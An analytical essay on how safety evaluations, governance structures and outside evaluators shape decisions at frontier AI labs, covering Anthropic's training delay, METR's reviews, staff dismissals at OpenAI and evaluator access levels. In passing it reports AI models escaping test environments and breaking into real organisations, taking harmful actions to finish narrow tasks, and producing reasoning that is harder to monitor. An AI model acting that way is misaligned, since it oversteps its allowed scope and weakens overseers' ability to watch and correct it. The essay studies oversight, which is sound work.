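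METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. For example, if a model had a 20% chance of being too risky, and the methods rated every safe model "low" but also 70% of the risky ones, a "low" rating would reduce that chance only to about 15%. Such a report may still be useful, because outsiders can examine the reasoning and point out its weak steps. But a company that plans to keep training larger models until a risk report finds too much risk needs methods that can detect an increase in risk.

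METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much better access when it reviewed the August version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

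Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR writes in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

None of these findings required Anthropic to stop training, because it had dropped its promise to pause in February.

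### What Anthropic announced

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for the most advanced AI and described the measures Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Four of them directly restrict what the company trains, releases or uses.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage where Amodei says the company had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security". Anthropic planned to use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei also said Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

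Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" more capable models require. The pause held back models that Anthropic was otherwise nearly ready to sell, while the training delay concerned one it had not yet begun to train, though the article and some other coverage treated the two as one decision. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

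As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one. Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

Fourteen days is short compared with how long outside testing has taken. SecureBio needed 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including the time OpenAI took to correct a problem. METR published its misalignment review more than three months after the date of the models it covered. A 14-day wait would let Anthropic respond to the results of quick tests, but most outside findings would arrive after the new model had started contributing to the development of the next one.

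*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

### Whether a finding caused the delay

Amodei wrote that the training delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. A test result or an outside review could still have influenced the decision, but he did not name one.

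The summer's break-ins are an obvious possible reason for the delay, despite his denial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed them on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Three months later, Anthropic said it was delaying training to improve security and alignment. The incidents may have convinced it that its standards were too low, even if no new incident prompted the delay. They explain the emphasis on theft less well, since they involved models escaping test environments rather than outsiders stealing the weights.

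Anthropic also wrote that it had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards. Anthropic had therefore found these tendencies in testing before it knew they had led to break-ins at real organisations. It may have been working on them already, but it announced a broad set of changes only after the break-ins. OpenAI's broad training pause that summer likewise followed the incident at Hugging Face.

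METR's October review gave Anthropic a strong reason to delay the training run. If the July models were safe mainly because of their limits, Anthropic needed better alignment and controls before training a model with fewer limits, and it said it would use the delay to work on both. METR published the review shortly before the training was due to start, so it could have influenced the decision. But Amodei did not cite the review as a reason, and Anthropic's staff could have reached the same conclusion from the limitations they had listed in August.

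Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours circulated that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and Nolan writes that some experts thought they were overblown. The rumours are unlikely to explain a delay to a training run that had been due to start in November.

The best evidence about Amodei's reasoning is his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He changed his mind about the pace of development in general before Anthropic announced any delay to a particular training run.

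The training delay therefore seems best described as conceptual use. Evidence about the speed of progress, the break-ins and perhaps METR's criticisms changed how Anthropic's leaders saw the risk, and they then applied a stricter standard to the next decision. An unpublished test result may also have played a more direct part. The delay would be better evidence that findings influence decisions if Anthropic published the standard its alignment and security had failed to meet, and what both must achieve before training starts.

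The release pause is closer to instrumental use, because Amodei tied it to a specific finding that the misuse classifiers were not good enough. The finding concerns safeguards, but it also depends on capability, since a more capable model needs better classifiers. Anthropic did not publish the test results or the standard for this decision either, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the classifiers meet the standard when releases resume.

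### How much time the delay buys

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group also used the model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay two later milestones.

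| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it would apply to every small improvement in a model.

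A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic's researchers can meanwhile keep improving their methods, running smaller experiments and training existing models further. A run that starts in January can use what they learned, so the resulting model may be better than one started in November. The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it would apply repeatedly and slows the research itself.

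The estimate depends on how much of future progress comes from large pretraining runs. If the next run is unusually important, postponing it will matter more than estimated.

In his essay, Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures estimate if the delay mainly affects the next product. Anthropic could lose customers because that model arrives six weeks late, but still reach a milestone expected a year later almost on schedule. However, the less the delay slows Anthropic's research, the less of its technical lead the company gives up.

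If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal or its model less willing to break rules, that would also be worth far more than delaying dangerous capabilities by a few days. Moving more than 100 people to safety work could matter more than the delay. Anthropic could have moved them without postponing the run, although the later start gives them more time before the model exists.

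### Supporters, critics and the question of motive

The AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. To slow development, Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. The group would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research.

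METR's review is a reason to take the group's objection seriously. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a model whose safety had fallen behind. A limit on computing power would avoid the need for that judgement, but it would not reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland still supported giving the government power to block dangerous training, although he thought disputed judgement calls were unavoidable given the state of risk assessment.

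Mowshowitz (2026) made a more basic criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw its competitors into a "race to the top", in which they copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that leading the field also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". On this view, a short delay does little to offset the pressure Anthropic puts on others to race.

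Others questioned Anthropic's motive. The company had gone public on 19 November, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement calling it unsafe. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, though they may have been reacting to other news. Good publicity could explain why Anthropic announced the delay so prominently, but it is less clear that it explains the delay itself, since the company could have said nothing and started on time.

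Before the delay, Karpf (2026) had objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection does not depend on Amodei being insincere, because a company that can choose when to slow down can choose a moment when it has little to lose by doing so.

That may have been true in November. One supporter, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought that Chinese developers were falling behind and noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing much ground to competitors. The commenter also cited the staff transfers and the security work as evidence that Anthropic was making real sacrifices.

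Another commenter asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned all along to spend the next six weeks on later stages of their training. A third replied that a fake delay would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it.

Anthropic could settle much of this by letting METR's embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, confirm that the run had been scheduled for November and report what the company did with the computing power instead.

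## Who decides, who can object and who sees the results

METR's embedded staff at Anthropic can see much of what the company knows about its models, but they can't stop a training run or a release, as Anthropic's executives can. How much a finding affects decisions therefore depends partly on who receives it, what they can do with it, and what happens to them if they object.

### What leads officials to use research

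*New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004) surveyed 833 Canadian government officials. Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research all played a significant role in government agencies at the same time, and the extent of each differed greatly between policy areas. A few factors explained how much officials used research, but their effects differed by type of use. So a change that makes a company cite its tests more often won't necessarily make it more willing to alter a launch because of them.

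An earlier article based on the same survey (Landry, Lamari and Amara, 2003) found that the characteristics of the research did not explain how much officials used it overall. The better predictors were the officials' own efforts to obtain research, whether anyone had adapted the research to their needs, their links with researchers, and the organisation they worked in.

AI developers should do well by these standards, because their testers work in the same company as the decision-makers and write reports specifically for them. The comparison is loose, since the survey covered university research and relied on what officials said they did. Close links also leave testers dependent on the people they advise, who set their budgets and can dismiss them.

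Weiss and Bucuvalas had officials in mental health agencies judge real studies to learn what makes a study seem useful to a decision maker (*Truth Tests and Utility Tests*, 1980). The officials seemed to apply two tests. The first was whether to believe the study, which depended on whether its methods were sound and its results matched their own experience. The second was whether the study was useful, which depended on whether it pointed to something feasible or challenged the way things were done.

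Officials could value a study that challenged current practice, which is encouraging. But if matching officials' experience can make up for a study's weak methods, a surprising result will need better evidence than an expected one. The unease some experts felt about OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 did poorly on both tests, because it contradicted favourable figures and did not suggest what to fix.

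In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations gather far more information than they use, often collect it after making the decision, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. One reason is that gathering information signals to others that the organisation decides things properly. People inside the organisation usually believe this too, so the practice needn't be cynical. Because organisations may gather information for this reason, a system card of several hundred pages is weak evidence that the tests in it affected the release.

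### Who approves a release

At OpenAI, separate research leaders cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which used to assess catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams now hold these responsibilities.

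Having somebody look at all the areas together matters more than whether the old team still exists. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the combination of hacking ability and long-range autonomy, which specialists who each assess one area could miss. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group can still look for such combinations.

The advisory group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who decides. The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decision if one is needed. Members serve for one year, and the leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. It also decides how much money and staff to put into safeguards. The group's independence therefore depends on executives being willing to keep appointing people who disagree with them, though none of this shows that the group tells executives what they want to hear.

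OpenAI (2025) says its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases. In September 2024, after the committee's 90-day review of safety practices, OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee can also demand reports from the leadership, but if executives describe an ambiguous test as reassuring, its members may have no reason to request the underlying results.

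On 28 May 2026, OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, the company writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. The list of conditions is the more useful part. If OpenAI had written, for example, that a release depended on the model staying within its authorised scope, a later test that showed otherwise would be a clear reason to reopen the decision.

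OpenAI's new framework does not promise to tell the public when the leadership rejects the advisory group's advice. Employees are more likely to find out, because they can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive information.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to go ahead. Under the version of the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4, if they chose to proceed, they had to send their decision, the capability report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust received this material before the company proceeded, but did not have to approve the decision. The 2026 policy requires their approval only if competitors' models are the main justification for going ahead.

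Google DeepMind and Amazon gave shorter accounts in the frameworks they published in February 2025. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response. When an Amazon model exceeds a threshold, the testing team reports it to senior leaders, including the chief security officer. These leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

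None of the four companies gives its testers the final say. This is reasonable because testers know a lot about a model's risks but much less about its benefits or the downsides of a delay. Companies could give testers a narrower power, such as certifying that they had enough time and access to reach a conclusion, which GPT-4o's testers could have used in May 2024.

### How twelve safety frameworks scored

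Companies differ widely in how much detail they give about these arrangements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported every score with quotations and reasons. They then weighted the criteria to give each company an overall percentage and a percentage in each of four areas.

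The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest scorer among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other ways of reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
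| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, probably because companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the technical work well. Most of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff outside the team responsible check whether the company follows its own rules.

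Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development and often left it unclear who could veto a decision. They concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The study checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring required judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their documents.

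Even Anthropic's 75% needs some care, because its Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the policy and helps make the decisions, and so is not fully independent of what the job is meant to check. An officer whom only the board could appoint or dismiss would be a stronger check on the chief executive, but might have less influence over daily work.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

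Formal powers are of little use if the people who know about a problem are afraid to mention it. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak had studied why the written reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. He was also METR's technical contact while METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni worked on the same investigation and on getting several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang, a programme manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

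OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give the specific reasons.

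According to press reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, which may have made the company quicker to suspect its staff.

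In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he did so. Balesni's work also required outside contacts, and the letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

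Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The letter also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The disappearing messages fit both, because people use them to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private. Their deletion may also have destroyed the evidence that would have settled the matter. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, which a safety researcher could leak as easily as anyone else.

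The most important disagreement is over whether OpenAI's rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. If OpenAI is right, other employees can avoid trouble by following the policies. But if the researchers are right, employees can't know which conversations with outside evaluators are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules that applied that summer.

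The dismissals matter mainly because they could affect whether people report future findings. They are not evidence that OpenAI suppressed one, since the letter does not accuse the company of hiding a particular test result, and OpenAI had already published that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

As an invented example, suppose ten employees notice a problem and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 97%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%. If only two people know about the problem, the same fear lowers the chance of a report from 51% to about 10%. Fear therefore reduces the chance of a report proportionally more when few people understand the evidence, as is often true of a new result.

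### Earlier warnings and legal protection

Employees can also speak up and be ignored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

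The two employees seem to have been right on an important point. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those monitors after learning what had gone wrong, so earlier ones might have done worse. Still, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and they apparently gave priority to the release schedule.

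OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports that it has broken its framework. But a warning that monitoring is too weak may not count as such a report if no rule sets how strong monitoring must be. It would also help to require executives to answer serious safety warnings in writing and send both the warning and the answer to the board committee. Executives could still put the schedule first, but they would have to sign that decision.

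The lawmakers asked Altman to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. A letter from members of Congress attracts attention, but a company can decline to answer it.

California's SB 53 gives risk staff firmer protection from retaliation. It covers staff who have reasonable cause to believe there is a serious danger or a breach of the law, and who report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

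METR and Redwood Research are not on that list, so this part of the law would probably not have protected the three even if OpenAI had dismissed them for discussing a danger with outside researchers. Working with outside evaluators was part of Korbak's job. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. Clear rules would make up for the missing legal protection better than a general promise to welcome dissent.

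They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it named METR as one of its new embedded assessors.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually had a few days to test a model by sending it questions. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, and proposes three levels of access.

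| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

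Deeper access mainly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions may not know whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a safeguard stopped it. Evaluators who can retrain the model can remove its refusals and test what it does without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. More time and information also help evaluators avoid false alarms, because they can rerun strange results and learn how the company did its own tests.

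Giving evaluators access can lead to leaks and takes staff time. An evaluator who knows how a company's filters work could help someone bypass them, and one who works with several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this is a practical concern. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements.

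In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it went beyond the usual arrangements in October 2026 by giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. With such access, someone who follows the company's internal discussions may see what it planned before a test and whether the result changed the plan, which tests of the model can't show.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair about the staff's access but overstates their power, because bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does.

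OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each group has an agreed scope, which may turn out to be narrower than the ongoing, employee-like access that Altman promised independent evaluators in September. But four groups with different specialities may notice things that one would miss.

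### Seeing, publishing and blocking

Publication terms have also improved. Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of its August risk report, but it has no veto over the embedded staff's reports and can require only narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

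Redactions can still matter a great deal. The redactions in METR's study of AI research at Anthropic meant that readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't check for themselves. Evaluators can help by stating what kind of material the company removed and whether their conclusions depend on it.

Delaying a report may do more damage than redacting it, because companies often make release decisions within days. A report that appears a month after launch can influence only later decisions, such as whether to add a safeguard or release the next model.

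| | What they see | Can they publish? | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No stated right | No |
| OpenAI's chief executive | The group's recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's board | Reports it requests | No stated right | Yes |
| OpenAI's employees | A summary on request, with exceptions | No | No |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
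| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever their agreed scope covers | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No |

People who can only see a result have to persuade somebody else to act on it. They may succeed, especially if they find a mistake in the company's reasoning. But the company can also say that independent experts examined the model, without mentioning that they disagreed with the company's conclusions.

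Companies find it much harder to ignore evaluators' findings when the evaluators have the right to publish them, because regulators, customers and investors can then read the report. A company that expects a critical report may fix the problem before publication, in which case the evaluators will have had more influence than the published version suggests.

If evaluators could block a release, their findings would count even if nobody at the company found them convincing. But their mistakes would also do more harm, and the company would have a strong reason to give them less access. Governments can deal with the access problem by requiring companies to provide it, and the European Commission already has powers to examine and restrict models. A private evaluator such as METR depends on the company's cooperation, and it isn't obvious that a nonprofit should decide by itself whether the public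 may use a product.

A reasonable compromise would be to let embedded evaluators delay a release once, for perhaps 30 days, if they publish their reasons. The company would still make the final decision, but only after hearing the objection. This right would do little for evaluators who have only three days of access through a chat window, because they would rarely learn enough to know when to use it.
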